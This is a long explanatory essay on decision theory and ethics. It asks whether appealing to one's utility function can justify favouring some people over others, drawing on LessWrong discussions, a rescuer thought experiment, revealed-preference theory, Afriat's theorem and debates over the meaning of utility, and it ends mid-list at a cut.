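# Can citing one's utility function justify ranking or discounting people?

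## Citing a utility function to defend unequal concern for people

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe what people choose and to work out what they should choose, given what they want. Some people also cite them in moral arguments. Asked why they would save a relative or a compatriot before a larger number of strangers, they answer that their utility function gives strangers less weight. But some utility function will fit almost any pattern of behaviour, so a person who did the opposite could defend that choice in the same way.

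In the early 2010s, a commenter called Perplexed gave an answer of this kind on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and artificial intelligence. The comment was on *People neglect small probability events*, a post about why people ignore unlikely outcomes even when the stakes are enormous. Perplexed argued that people should discount large utilities rather than small probabilities, because saving two lives need not be worth twice as much as saving one.

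Another commenter asked whether Perplexed's utility function treated "a life saved by Perplexed" differently from just "a life". The reasoning was that if only the total number of people alive matters, and each extra person adds a little less value than the one before, the decrease is negligible over one or two people because the total already runs to billions. If the value of a population of seven billion is proportional to the logarithm of its size, for instance, saving two people is worth twice as much as saving one, to within one part in ten billion. For the second life to count for noticeably less, the function has to count something narrower than lives in general, such as lives that Perplexed saves or lives close to Perplexed.

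In a first reply, Perplexed accepted the narrower count. Perplexed values other people's lives mostly as a means, because people do one another favours, but also because evolution has instilled an instinct to value the welfare of kin. Kinship and favours form chains, so Perplexed discounts other people by "remoteness", which grows as genetic and social ties weaken. In a second reply, Perplexed asked what difference any of this made, writing "This is my utility function we are talking about" and adding that it serves only to decide Perplexed's own actions.

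Perplexed's second reply drew on the economist Ken Binmore's *Game Theory and the Social Contract*. Perplexed took from it the idea that people hold two sets of values. They run their own lives by one set, which can be as selfish or as generous as they please. They use the other when they negotiate a social contract without knowing who they will turn out to be, and in that negotiation even an egoist bargains for equality. Perplexed was therefore not proposing remoteness as a rule for a whole society.

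The other commenter challenged the evolutionary part of the argument without disputing the theory, asking what Perplexed would say to a utilitarian who claimed that the evolution of ideas had instilled the habit of valuing everyone's welfare equally, kin or not. Perplexed doubted that such a habit could have spread except as an idea that is good at spreading itself, and later added that instincts shaped by natural selection have "a kind of nobility" from their origin. The commenter replied that Perplexed had originally claimed only that evolution put the value there, not that this made it noble, and that a utilitarian could say the same "with equal credibility". Perplexed answered that the instinct, unlike a self-serving idea, had a noble genealogy because it had kept an ancestral line alive for many generations. By this point Perplexed was defending the discount partly by its origin, and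 no longer just by the fact of having it.

### A rescuer and her weights

Remoteness is a vague measure, and nobody's life hung on that thread. A simpler case makes the parts easier to see. A rescuer with one boat can reach one person from her own town or three people from elsewhere, and there is no time for both trips. She is equally sure of success either way. None of the four has ever done her a favour or is likely to. She saves the one, and the three drown. When people ask her about it, she says that this is what her utility function says, and she writes it down:

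U = w × (townspeople saved) + (others saved)

Saving the neighbour scores w and saving the three scores 3, so the function favours what she did whenever w is above 3.

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes preferences from general value judgements, because saying that someone prefers X to Y describes that person, while saying that X is better than Y makes a claim about X and Y. Some writers treat a preference as an attitude, and others treat it as a disposition to choose. The rescuer's sentence can have either meaning.

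The meaning of "utility" has changed over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used it to mean a measure of pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically use it to mean a measure of preference, so an outcome has higher utility for an agent if the agent prefers it. In Bentham's sense, the rescuer would be claiming that saving her neighbour produces more happiness than saving the three, and anybody could dispute that by counting how many people each death would leave bereaved. In the modern sense, she has said that she prefers a world in which the neighbour lives to one in which the three do. This doesn't imply that she is selfish, since a parent who would rather die than let a child die also has a utility function.

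The weight w is the factor by which the function multiplies a person's life or welfare. To rank people is to order them, or the groups they belong to, by how much their lives or interests count, and any w above 1 puts the rescuer's townspeople ahead of everyone else. To discount people is to give them less than the standard weight because of distance, date, kinship, nationality or some other trait. Whether the rescuer discounts outsiders therefore depends on which weight is taken as standard. If w is 4, her formula as written counts each outsider as 1 and each of her townspeople as 4. Dividing the whole formula by 4 makes each of her townspeople count as 1 and each outsider as a quarter. Both versions always recommend the same trip, so the choice between "I care specially about my own" and "I discount outsiders" is a choice of description, though it can matter a good deal to the outsiders.

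Much unequal treatment doesn't require unequal weights, which is why the story fixes the rescuer's chances and rules out favours. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If rough water on the far side gave her a 30% chance of saving all three people there and a 70% chance of saving none, that trip would save 0.9 people on average. A rescuer who weighted everyone equally would then choose the one person she was certain to save. When people talk of discounting distant or future people, they often mean that they doubt their help will arrive, and that doubt belongs in the probabilities. Under Perplexed's appeal to reciprocity, a neighbour's survival matters for what the neighbour may do later, so a stranger with the same habit of returning favours would matter as much. The kin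 instinct is closer to a true weight because it attaches to the person whatever comes of saving them.

The content of a utility function is what it assigns value to and how much. The rescuer's function assigns value to lives, with the value of townspeople's lives multiplied by w. Her having a utility function at all is a separate fact, which would still be true if w were 1 or a tenth.

### What the sentence might be for

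What the rescuer achieves by citing her utility function depends on who asked and why. A journalist may only want an explanation. If she has a settled attachment to her town, and w describes how strong it is, her answer rules out other explanations, such as that she miscounted the people in the water, panicked, or did not know that the one was a neighbour. The journalist can also use her answer to predict what she would do in the next flood. But an explanation need not justify what someone did, just as an arsonist's love of fires explains his actions without justifying them.

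Her superior at the rescue service worries instead that she makes up a new rule each time. To him, citing the function is a claim of consistency. It implies that her preferences form a single ordering and that she used the same w for this choice as for last month's. Decision theorists have formal conditions for this, called consistency requirements, which apply whatever the agent prefers. The best known is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If she meets the requirements, her superior learns that she is not choosing at random, but he may still wish that she had a different rule.

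She may also ask herself that night whether she did what she had reason to do. Citing her utility function helps answer this by connecting the act with what she cares about. Philosophers call this an instrumental justification, which shows that an action served the agent's ends but doesn't defend those ends. How much it can reassure her depends on where reasons come from. It can reassure her more on the Humean view, named after David Hume, that an agent's reasons for action depend on that agent's own desires or values than it can on other views.

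The sister of one of the drowned is asking instead for a justification to others, meaning a reason that the people affected by the act could be expected to recognise as one. She can believe everything she is told about w and still not have heard such a reason. She has a utility function too, and her brother ranks high in it. Perplexed's reply that the function only governs Perplexed's own actions would not help the rescuer here, because leaving her brother in the water was one of the rescuer's own actions.

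People easily slide between these uses, partly because the sentence tends to end the discussion. For example, in *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*, a story by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teacher known as the Watcher asks a class whether it is right to save a drowning child at the cost of ruining one's clothes. Every pupil signals yes except Keltham, who thinks it would be okay for an adult to spend fifteen seconds taking off very expensive clothes first. He first defends this by saying that his utility function is what it is, which the narrator remarks was neither friendly nor "inviting of further argument". The others argue anyway, and eventually make some progress with him by pointing out that a rescuer may not be sure of being able to call on anyone else. So even Keltham was still open to discussing his conduct after citing his utility function. One reader of the story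 wanted the Watcher to also tell the class that the boy's choice was valid given his utility function, but that the function was awful and decent people should shun him for it. That reader can, without contradiction, accept that Keltham is consistent and deny that he has justified his choice to others.

### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

Keltham's line resembles a well-known LessWrong slogan that also comes from Yudkowsky, "The utility function is not up for grabs". He wrote it in a passage about how long he would like to live, where he compared two gambles, each with an 80.0001% chance of survival. The first offered a finite number of years, N. The second offered an 80% chance of eternal life and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex of years (a one followed by 10^100 zeros). He said he would take the second gamble however large N was.

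Valuing longer life without any upper bound has awkward consequences. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky describe an agent who must choose between a probable life of 10^(10^10) years and near-certain death with a chance of about 1 in 10^1000 of living unimaginably longer. Most people prefer the first option, however long a life the second offers. But if that life is long enough, the move from the first option to the second can be split into many small steps, and an agent who maximises expected utility with an unbounded function ends up accepting the near-certain death. The agent could escape this result by deciding that it never wanted so much life, but according to the slogan, an uncomfortable answer is not by itself a reason to change the values used in the calculation.

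*The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, an entry by Nesov and Davis on the community's wiki, states the idea in general form. According to the entry, decision theory helps an agent win but does not define winning, and rationality alone cannot constrain what people want unless their wants are inconsistent or they are wrong about what they want. An earlier version made an exception only for logically contradictory wants. Vladimir Nesov added the other exception because a belief about one's goals can be coherent and still misreport them. This gives the rescuer's critics a second way to challenge her, since they can ask whether w is really 4 or whether she chose that number after the event.

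The slogan confused people even on LessWrong. In January 2012, a user called DanielLC objected on the discussion page for *The utility function is not up for grabs* (PeerInfinity, Davis and colleagues, 2009) that the slogan had things backwards. He argued that evidence and prior probabilities determine what a person should believe, but everyone can have their own utility function, so it surely *is* up for grabs. Nesov replied the next day that a utility function is like a prior in that the agent cannot change it, because it is part of the statement of the problem.

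DanielLC took the slogan as a remark about freedom, and someone who reads it that way may conclude that their values are their own and others should leave them alone. Nesov's version instead constrains the agent, who must solve the problem with the values she has. Even if this rule is right, it covers how an agent should reason from her values, not what other people may think of them. Someone who quotes the slogan to the drowned man's sister is answering a complaint with a rule for solving decision problems.

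That leaves two views of the rescuer's defence. The first is that her appeal to her utility function does justify something. Her ends are her own and give her reasons to act, so "this is what I value" is a real reason, at least for her and possibly for others who respect her right to have ends of her own. The second is that the bare fact that her function gives the neighbour more weight justifies nothing to anybody. Only the function's content could justify her choice, so she would have to point to something about neighbours, or about what she and they owe one another, that makes one of them worth more of her concern than three strangers.

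## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

A utility function that favours what someone did is easy to come by, because anyone can build one from a record of that person's actions. Take each situation the person faces, together with everything that has happened up to then, and call it the history h. For each action a open to the person at that point, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the person takes a after h, and 0 if not.

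The function fits because the action taken always has the highest number among those available. For the rescuer on the night of the flood, it assigns 1 to fetching her neighbour and 0 to fetching the three. For a colleague who would have fetched the three, swapping the 1 and the 0 gives a function that fits equally well. You can build either function from what the rescuers do, without knowing what they care about.

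Adding up the scores over a lifetime creates a problem. Suppose the rescuer rows out in every storm and drowns in the tenth, for a total of 10. If she had stayed ashore that night, she would have lost one point but lived to earn dozens more, so staying ashore would have scored higher. The function can avoid this by giving 0 to everything that follows a departure from what she actually does. Staying ashore then leaves her with 9, so the life she actually led scores highest again.

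The economist John Quiggin wrote that any consistent pattern of choice amounts to maximising some function. *Zombie Rationality*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, replied that this is true of any pattern of choice, consistent or not. Its proof starts by assuming that no utility function fits certain series of actions. But an agent could get a utility of 1 from performing any of those series and 0 from performing any other. Performing one of them would maximise that agent's utility, so a utility function fits it after all.

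The proof works only if the class of functions is unrestricted, as the post says. The troublemaker's function scores whole series of actions. The post also allows the date as an input, so a goal that changes daily can be written as one fixed function of the date and everything else. Quiggin had allowed that looser notions of optimisation can cover inconsistent choices, so the two disagreed mostly about what to call those notions. It matters a good deal for the rescuer whether anyone holds her to a stricter notion of optimisation.

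### Counting only lives saved

Suppose an outcome consists only of how many people the rescuer saves, written (townspeople, others). On the night of the flood she chose (1, 0) over (0, 3). Her formula was U = w × (townspeople saved) + (others saved). If a tie counts as a fit, that choice and two later calls put these limits on w:

| She saves | She leaves | Scores | Condition on w |
|---|---|---|---|
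| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | w against 3 | w ≥ 3 |
| (0, 10) | (3, 0) | 10 against 3w | w ≤ 10/3 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 8) | 2w against 8 | w ≥ 4 |

The first two calls require w to lie between 3 and 3⅓. The third requires a w of at least 4, so no constant weight fits all three. If she has told her superior that she used the same w every time, he can now show that she didn't.

She might answer that her concern for her neighbours doesn't grow in proportion to their number. Let f(t) be the value of saving t townspeople, so that U = f(t) + (others saved). The three calls now require f(1) to be at least 3, f(2) to be at least 8 and f(3) to be at most 10. The values 5, 8.5 and 9.5 meet these conditions. With them, the first townsperson counts for as much as five other people, the second adds 3.5 and the third adds only 1. Perplexed made the same kind of point in remarking that saving two lives need not be worth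 twice as much as saving one. Her new function is more complicated than the one she wrote down, but it is still a function of lives saved.

Two more calls come in. On one she saves eight others and leaves three townspeople. On the other she has to choose between two groups of neighbours, and saves the group of three over the group of two. Together with the earlier choice of (2, 0) over (0, 8), this gives

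U(2, 0) ≥ U(0, 8) ≥ U(3, 0) ≥ U(2, 0).

The chain begins and ends with U(2, 0), so all three numbers must be equal. A function that gives every outcome the same number would fit these choices, but it would fit any others too. We can rule it out by assuming that saving three townspeople is better than saving two. The last ≥ then becomes >, and U(2, 0) would have to be larger than itself. So no function of lives saved can fit these choices if it counts an extra life as a gain.

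She can still escape by writing the occasion into the outcome. Say the three calls in the loop came on a Monday, a Tuesday and a Wednesday. If w is 5 on Mondays, two townspeople score 10 and beat eight others. If w is 2 on Tuesdays, three townspeople score 6 and lose to eight others. Any positive w will do for Wednesday. One function of the day and the lives saved now fits everything. It works because saving two townspeople on Monday and saving two on Wednesday have become different outcomes. No outcome turns up in more than one choice, so no chain of choices can come back to its start. (Whether she is entitled to redescribe outcomes like this is a separate matter from whether the arithmetic works.)

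### Afriat's theorem

Some utility function fits a shopper's recorded purchases as long as they contain no such loops. Afriat (1964) worked on this case in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, and economists call the result Afriat's theorem. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey the theorem and its many extensions in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

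On trip t the shopper faces prices pₜ and buys a basket xₜ. If some other basket y would have cost no more, the shopper could have had y and took xₜ, and economists call xₜ "revealed preferred" to y, written xₜ R y. If y would have cost strictly less, they write xₜ P y, for strictly revealed preferred, because the shopper could have bought y and spent the change on a little extra. The theorem covers utility functions in which more goods are always better. One of these fits the record if and only if the record contains no loop of the form

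x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ, with xₖ P x₁.

Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference, and it's easy to break. Suppose apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and a shopper buys four apples and two loaves for 10. Two apples and four loaves would have cost 8. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys two apples and four loaves for 10. The first week's basket would now have cost 8. Each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so both trips can't fit any utility function of apples and loaves in which more is better.

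When there is no loop, the theorem also supplies a function. It guarantees a number uₜ for each trip and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of trips s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket xₜ bought on trip t, and λₜ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper on that trip. The inequality means that no recorded basket's utility exceeds uₜ by more than λₜ times its extra cost at trip t's prices. The utility of any basket x is then defined as the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) across all trips. This gives xₜ a utility of exactly uₜ. Any basket the shopper could have afforded on trip t costs no more than xₜ did, so its utility is at most uₜ. The function therefore fits every purchase.

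The requirement that more goods are always better matters here, just as the extra life did in the rescuer's loop. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some such requirement, a constant function fits every possible set of purchases, so the hypothesis that people maximise utility has no testable consequences.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms

Gambles make further demands on the agent. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked these out in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out their result. Write A ≼ B when the agent finds B at least as preferable as A, and A ∼ B when the agent is indifferent. Write {pA, (1−p)B} for a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The four axioms are:

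- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B for some p. Some gamble between the worst option and the best is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p. Mixing the same third option into both leaves their ranking as it was.

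Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, for some utility function. When outcomes are certain and there are finitely many of them, the first two axioms alone guarantee a utility function.

People do break the axioms. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people choose the certain $2,400 first and then the 33% chance of $2,500. If the utility of getting nothing is set at 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × u($2,500) and the second requires it to be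 smaller, so no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both.

A common defence of these choices is that ending up with nothing hurts more if you could have had $2,400 for sure. Someone who accepts that defence can count "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a separate outcome and give it a very low utility, so that the choices fit a utility function. This is the same trick as the rescuer's with the days of the week, though most people will find it more reasonable here.

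### Is the trivial function a fallacy?

So some utility function is certain to fit any behaviour only if we may describe outcomes however we like. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about what this means for the function that assigns 1 to whatever happens and 0 to everything else. One maintained that a utility function can always reproduce a person's behaviour, though for an irrational person it may have to be absurdly complicated and include, say, a strong preference for sneezing at one particular second. Another compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. This critic argued that the function makes no predictions, and that one could just as well assign a rock a utility of 1 for lying still and 0 for leaping into the air.

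The defender answered that a fallacy has to be a false statement, and attaching a function to behaviour is an activity, which can't be true or false. The construction does map states of the world to numbers, so it is a utility function by the defender's definition. In a related exchange, another defender thought it was useful in practice as a common format for comparing very different agents, such as a human and a machine. The critic replied that you have to know what the agent will do before you can assign the numbers, so the numbers play no part in how the agent decides.

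The critic also denied that the trivial function is a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, partly because it takes only the values 0 and 1. That reason isn't quite right, because their theorem allows outcomes to score 0 and 1, with gambles between them scoring something in between. The critic's better reason was that accepting a gamble is itself an action. Suppose the rescuer agrees to toss a coin between two trips that she would never choose outright. The toss scores 0 under the averaging rule, since both trips score 0, but it scores 1 under the trivial function, since she agreed to it. Because of this conflict, the construction doesn't extend to gambles in any simple way.

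The defender is right that some utility function fits any behaviour, but the critic is right that this fit isn't evidence about the agent. Writing the function down is no error, but treating its fit as evidence is the sharpshooter's error. The rescuer would make it if she argued that, because some utility function must fit what she did, she weights townspeople by w. The function that is certain to exist contains no townspeople and no w. Her own formula was informative about her because it could have turned out wrong, as it did on the third call.

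Researchers who worry about advanced AI have had a similar argument. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, argued that every behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that isn't directed at a goal, so maximising one does not show that a system has goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum reply, accepted the logic but held that Shah had missed an important connection between the axioms and goals. A later reply from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objected that Shah had treated the matter as one of strict implication, when what seems to matter is how probable different behaviours become. A condition can change those probabilities without ruling out any behaviour.

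That correction is fair, and it applies to people too. A simple formula that keeps predicting the rescuer's choices becomes somewhat more credible with each correct prediction, even though a complicated rival would always fit too. The trivial function gains no credibility this way, because it would have fitted whichever way she rowed.

### Red-haired people

Suppose the rescuer had written a different formula:

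U = w × (red-haired people saved) + (others saved)

Saving one red-haired person over three others still requires w ≥ 3, the second and third calls still rule out a constant weight, and the five choices still form a loop until the rescuer counts the day as part of the outcome. The axioms also stay the same, because A, B and C stand for any options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory offers a minimal account of rationality that sets aside more substantial questions about which values are appropriate. A rescuer with w at 1 can satisfy all four axioms. So can one with w at a tenth, who would let nine of her neighbours drown to save one stranger, and one who gives strangers a negative weight and would pay to have them drown.

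The last of these people violates the earlier condition that saving an extra life is always a gain, but that condition is not one of the axioms. It rules out a constant function, which would otherwise fit any behaviour, just as Afriat's theorem assumes a shopper who wants more goods. It is also the only condition on the rescuer that concerns people, but it leaves open how much more one person's life counts than another's.

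### How many functions fit the same choices

If only lives saved matter, and an extra life is always a gain, then the rescuer's choice to save one townsperson over three outsiders shows that she ranks one townsperson above one outsider, since saving three outsiders is better than saving one. It doesn't show by how much. Her first three calls fit the values 5, 8.5 and 9.5 for saving one, two and three townspeople, but they also fit 3.5, 9 and 9.5. The calls do show that her concern has tailed off by the third townsperson, who adds at most 2, while the first two together add at least 8. They don't show whether her concern starts to tail off with the second, who adds less than the first under the first set of values (3.5 compared with 5) but more under the second set (5.5 compared with 3.5).

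Similarly, a record of purchases at fixed prices can never show that a shopper's utility function isn't concave. A concave function has no increasing returns, so the utility of the average of two baskets is never less than the average of their utilities. Dziewulski and colleagues note that if any function in which more is better fits a set of purchases, a concave one fits too.

Even a complete record of choices between sure outcomes would not determine the scores a utility function assigns. If we square every score from the simple formula with w at 4, the outcomes stay in the same order, so the same trip always scores highest. But saving one townsperson now scores 16 and saving one outsider scores 1, instead of 4 and 1. Anyone who inferred her weight from the ratio of the scores would think it had quadrupled, although she would still give up one townsperson for five outsiders and not for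 three.

Her choices between gambles can show which of the two functions fits her. Suppose she can either save three outsiders for certain or try to save one townsperson, with nobody surviving if she fails. Under the original formula, the three outsiders score 3 and the townsperson scores 4, so she would be indifferent if the attempt had a 75% chance of success. Under the squared version, they score 9 and 16, so she would be indifferent at 56.25%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use choices like these to turn an ordering of options into a measure of how far apart the options are.

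Even a full set of preferences over gambles doesn't fix the utility function's zero point or unit. If u fits those preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. The rescuer's score for her neighbour therefore has meaning only relative to her own scores for other outcomes. It can't be compared with the score the drowned man's sister gives her brother, because the two women's choices don't fix a common unit.

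All of this assumes that the function values townspeople as such. Suppose every townsperson on the rescuer's record had red hair and nobody else on it did. Then a formula that values red-haired people would fit the record as well as one that values townspeople, and so might one that values people in the water close to her dock. The formulas would assign different values only on some later call, when a dark-haired townsperson was far from the dock.

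## Record of choices, state of mind or measure of goodness

The rescuer knows that she went out for a neighbour and that his red hair had nothing to do with it. Whether this settles which utility function is hers depends on what a utility function is. If it only records her choices, the formula about townspeople and the formula about red-haired people are equally hers until she responds to a later call in a way that fits only one of them. If it measures her desires, one formula can be right and the other wrong even though both fit everything she has done. If it measures how good the outcomes are, both may be wrong, even if they match her choices and desires. So if she says "I left the three because my utility function ranks them lower", her claim means something different in each case.

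### Numbers written down after the choice

Ken Binmore, whose account of the social contract Perplexed borrowed, holds that utilities record choices. In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Lehtinen (2011) quotes and criticises Binmore's remarks on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which Adam and Eve each play either Dove or Hawk. Each scores 3 if both play Dove and 2 if both play Hawk. If only one plays Hawk, that player scores 4 and the other scores 1.

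To find Adam's numbers, Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had already chosen Dove. If Adam would choose Hawk, we give him a higher number for playing Hawk against Dove than for playing Dove against Dove. We find his other two numbers in the same way, by asking what he would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Hawk. Since the numbers are derived from Adam's choices, Binmore thinks it is "nonsense" to say that Adam chooses Hawk because its utility is greater. He calls this mistake the causal utility fallacy. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already warned against it in *Games and Decisions* (1957).

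Gambles make the fallacy more tempting, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers look like measured amounts. Around 1950 the economists Paul Samuelson and William Baumol complained that this seemed to bring back the measurable utility their field had given up. HET Website's *The Early Debates* explains that they had missed that the theory starts from preferences between gambles and works out the utilities of outcomes from those. The rescuer's neighbour scores 4 against the three outsiders' 3 because of how the rescuer ranks gambles on saving them, and the scores don't cause that ranking.

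On this account, the rescuer has said that she left the three because she is someone who leaves three outsiders for one neighbour. This places the choice in a pattern, and setting w at 4 compactly describes many choices she has not yet had to make. Her superior, who wondered whether that night was a fluke, learns something from it. But it doesn't answer the drowned man's sister, who asked what could be said for the choice, because the pattern consists only of that choice and others like it.

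Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that utility gives nobody a reason to choose one way or the other, but allows a harmless reading of "Adam chooses Hawk because its utility is greater." It can be a loose way of saying that Adam prefers the outcome and that people choose what they prefer. This reading requires preferring to be different from choosing, and Lehtinen argues that in a game it has to be. Adam can't choose between both players playing Dove and both playing Hawk, because each outcome also depends on Eve's choice. Yet his payoffs rank the two, and he would take the first if offered it.

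People also have preferences that none of their choices could reveal. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. The rescuer presumably wanted the river not to flood that night, but none of her trips in the boat could have shown that. A defender of the record account can add hypothetical choices, such as what she would do if she controlled the weather. But then most of the record consists of choices nobody has observed, and the obvious way to work out what they would be is to consider her state of mind.

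### Choices that go against desires

Many philosophers take utility to describe a state of mind. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, an act's utility measures how strongly the agent desires to perform it. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, calls this the realist or substantive interpretation of utility. On this interpretation, the strength of a preference is a real fact about someone's state of mind, which their choices may reveal but don't constitute.

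If desires and choices are different things, a person can consistently choose against his desires. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a man whose desires we could measure with an "ultimate happiness measure" and who always acts to minimize it. He may have a mental problem, or he may be following a rule of thumb that has nothing to do with what he wants. His choices are orderly, so some preference ordering fits them, but that ordering is the reverse of his desires. Rubinstein and Salant think it would be absurd to treat it as a guide to his well-being.

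In a less extreme example, a decision maker receives the files of two candidates, A and B, stacked alphabetically. The decision maker likes the top of a pile, so picks A without looking inside the files. An observer wrongly concludes that the decision maker thinks A is the better candidate.

Something similar could be true of the rescuer. Suppose she wants as many people as possible to live and has no favourites, but she always answers the first radio call, and her neighbours always get through first because they know the frequency. Her logbook could then fit a w of 4, although the w in her desires is 1. Her claim that her utility function ranks outsiders lower would be true if the function records choices, but false if it measures desires. She might believe the claim because she has read the logbook and drawn the same conclusion as everyone else.

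Her answer could be mistaken, but it can now explain what she did. When she tells the journalist that she cares more about her neighbours, she rules out the story about the radio.

### Whether economists need minds

Some economists think their theories should not refer to people's minds. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics" in 2008. They held that only choices are evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choices are the same theory. On that view, there is no difference for economics between a rescuer who loves her neighbours and one who listens to the radio, provided they would make the same trips.

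Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still treat them as evidence of something else. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests this, since what choices reveal is presumably something other than the choices themselves.

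Their positive argument has three premises. First, the best economic theories of decision-making contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. Second, in any normal science, people should provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories presuppose, unless they have independent grounds for doubting those theories. Third, economics is a normal science. It follows that people should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real, just as they accept electrons, which can't be directly observed either.

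A behaviourist can resist the first step by saying that a function in a theory of choice is only a convenient summary of choices. Dietrich and List answer that preferences motivate actions, which is a good sign that they are mental states. They also think the disagreement matters in practice, and give an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and small apples, the same guest takes the small one. No ordering of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may have a complicated set of preferences about apples in company, or may be following a rule of politeness. Both explanations fit the choices, but they lead us to expect different answers if we ask the guest about them, and possibly different behaviour at the next dinner.

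Two rescuers may have identical logbooks even if one favours her neighbours out of fondness and the other because she dreads what they will say about her. To learn their motives, we could ask them, or see whom each saves when nobody in town will ever find out who else was in the water.

Dietrich and List's argument supports taking preferences in general to be real, but not any particular claim about what someone prefers. The rescuer still needs evidence that her w is 4, or that it concerns townspeople at all. The argument only implies that evidence other than the trips could bear on these claims.

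Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also wants to explain choices by people's beliefs and desires, but thinks that the preferences in decision theory are the wrong things to look for in their minds. We explain why someone picked up a mug by citing a plain desire for coffee. The preferences in decision theory are much more detailed. If someone would leave the coffee when running late, or when there wasn't enough left for a flatmate, the description of the outcome has to include the time and how much coffee is left, or the choices look inconsistent. Few people reaching for a mug have an attitude towards all of these details.

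Thoma therefore prefers to treat these detailed preferences as patterns of choice, which give evidence of the simpler desires behind them. This also lets the theory cover choices made from habit, impulse or careful deliberation, and even the choices of rats and pigeons, to which researchers have applied it. A full description of the rescuer's outcome would mention one townsperson alive, three outsiders dead, equal chances of success and no favours owed, but as she rowed she just wanted to reach her neighbour.

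Someone who takes preferences to be mental can answer that they need not be conscious thoughts. The rescuer's preference may be whatever state or process in her produces all of these choices, including those she would make in other circumstances. Suppose she would have gone to the three if one of them had been a child, but none of her calls has ever involved a child. A function that ignores children fits every choice in her logbook but misdescribes her mind, because a child would have changed her choice. So saying that a function describes her mind claims more than saying that it fits her logbook.

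This answer explains rather little about a single night, because it says only that something in the rescuer made her go. It explains more about hundreds of varied calls, because only some kinds of mind would make all of those choices, but she is explaining a single night. If Thoma is right, the rescuer's utility function is a clue to her attachment to the town, and if Dietrich and List are right, it measures that attachment. In both cases the attachment explains the trip, and she could have cited it without mentioning a utility function. Whether the attachment also gives her a reason to go is a separate question.

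### Preferred or preferable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the utility of an outcome as the extent to which it is "preferred, or preferable" to the alternatives. These can differ, because someone can prefer an outcome that isn't worth preferring. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, pointed out a similar ambiguity among economists, who use the word both for whatever represents a person's preferences and for that person's good.

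If the rescuer's function measures how good outcomes are, she has said that it was better for her neighbour to live and three other people to die than the other way round. That is a claim about the outcomes rather than about herself, so she can't establish it by being sincere or producing her logbook, and the sister can deny it without calling her a liar. The claim may still be true, perhaps because something about neighbours makes their survival count for more, but she would have to say what that is.

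Wedgwood argues that rational people maximise the expectation of a certain kind of objective goodness, rather than expected utility understood as a measure of what they prefer. One objection to the preference view is that it is unclear why preferences should have the authority to dictate what we should do if we can resist them. Wedgwood's main argument is that if preferences are the mental states that defenders of this view take them to be, then even an ideally rational person's preferences need not satisfy the axioms that would let a utility function measure them.

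The rescuer could accept his conclusion and still row to her neighbour, but she would then have to explain why that trip had the most expected goodness. She can't do that by citing her utility function if it measures only what she prefers.

### Harsanyi's sum

Mathematics may seem to offer a way from preferences to goodness. Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person, but he never explained why they should add. From the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi tried to supply the missing argument. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his best-known theorem. It concerns gambles that affect a fixed group of people, and it has three conditions:

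- The ranking of gambles from worse to better overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
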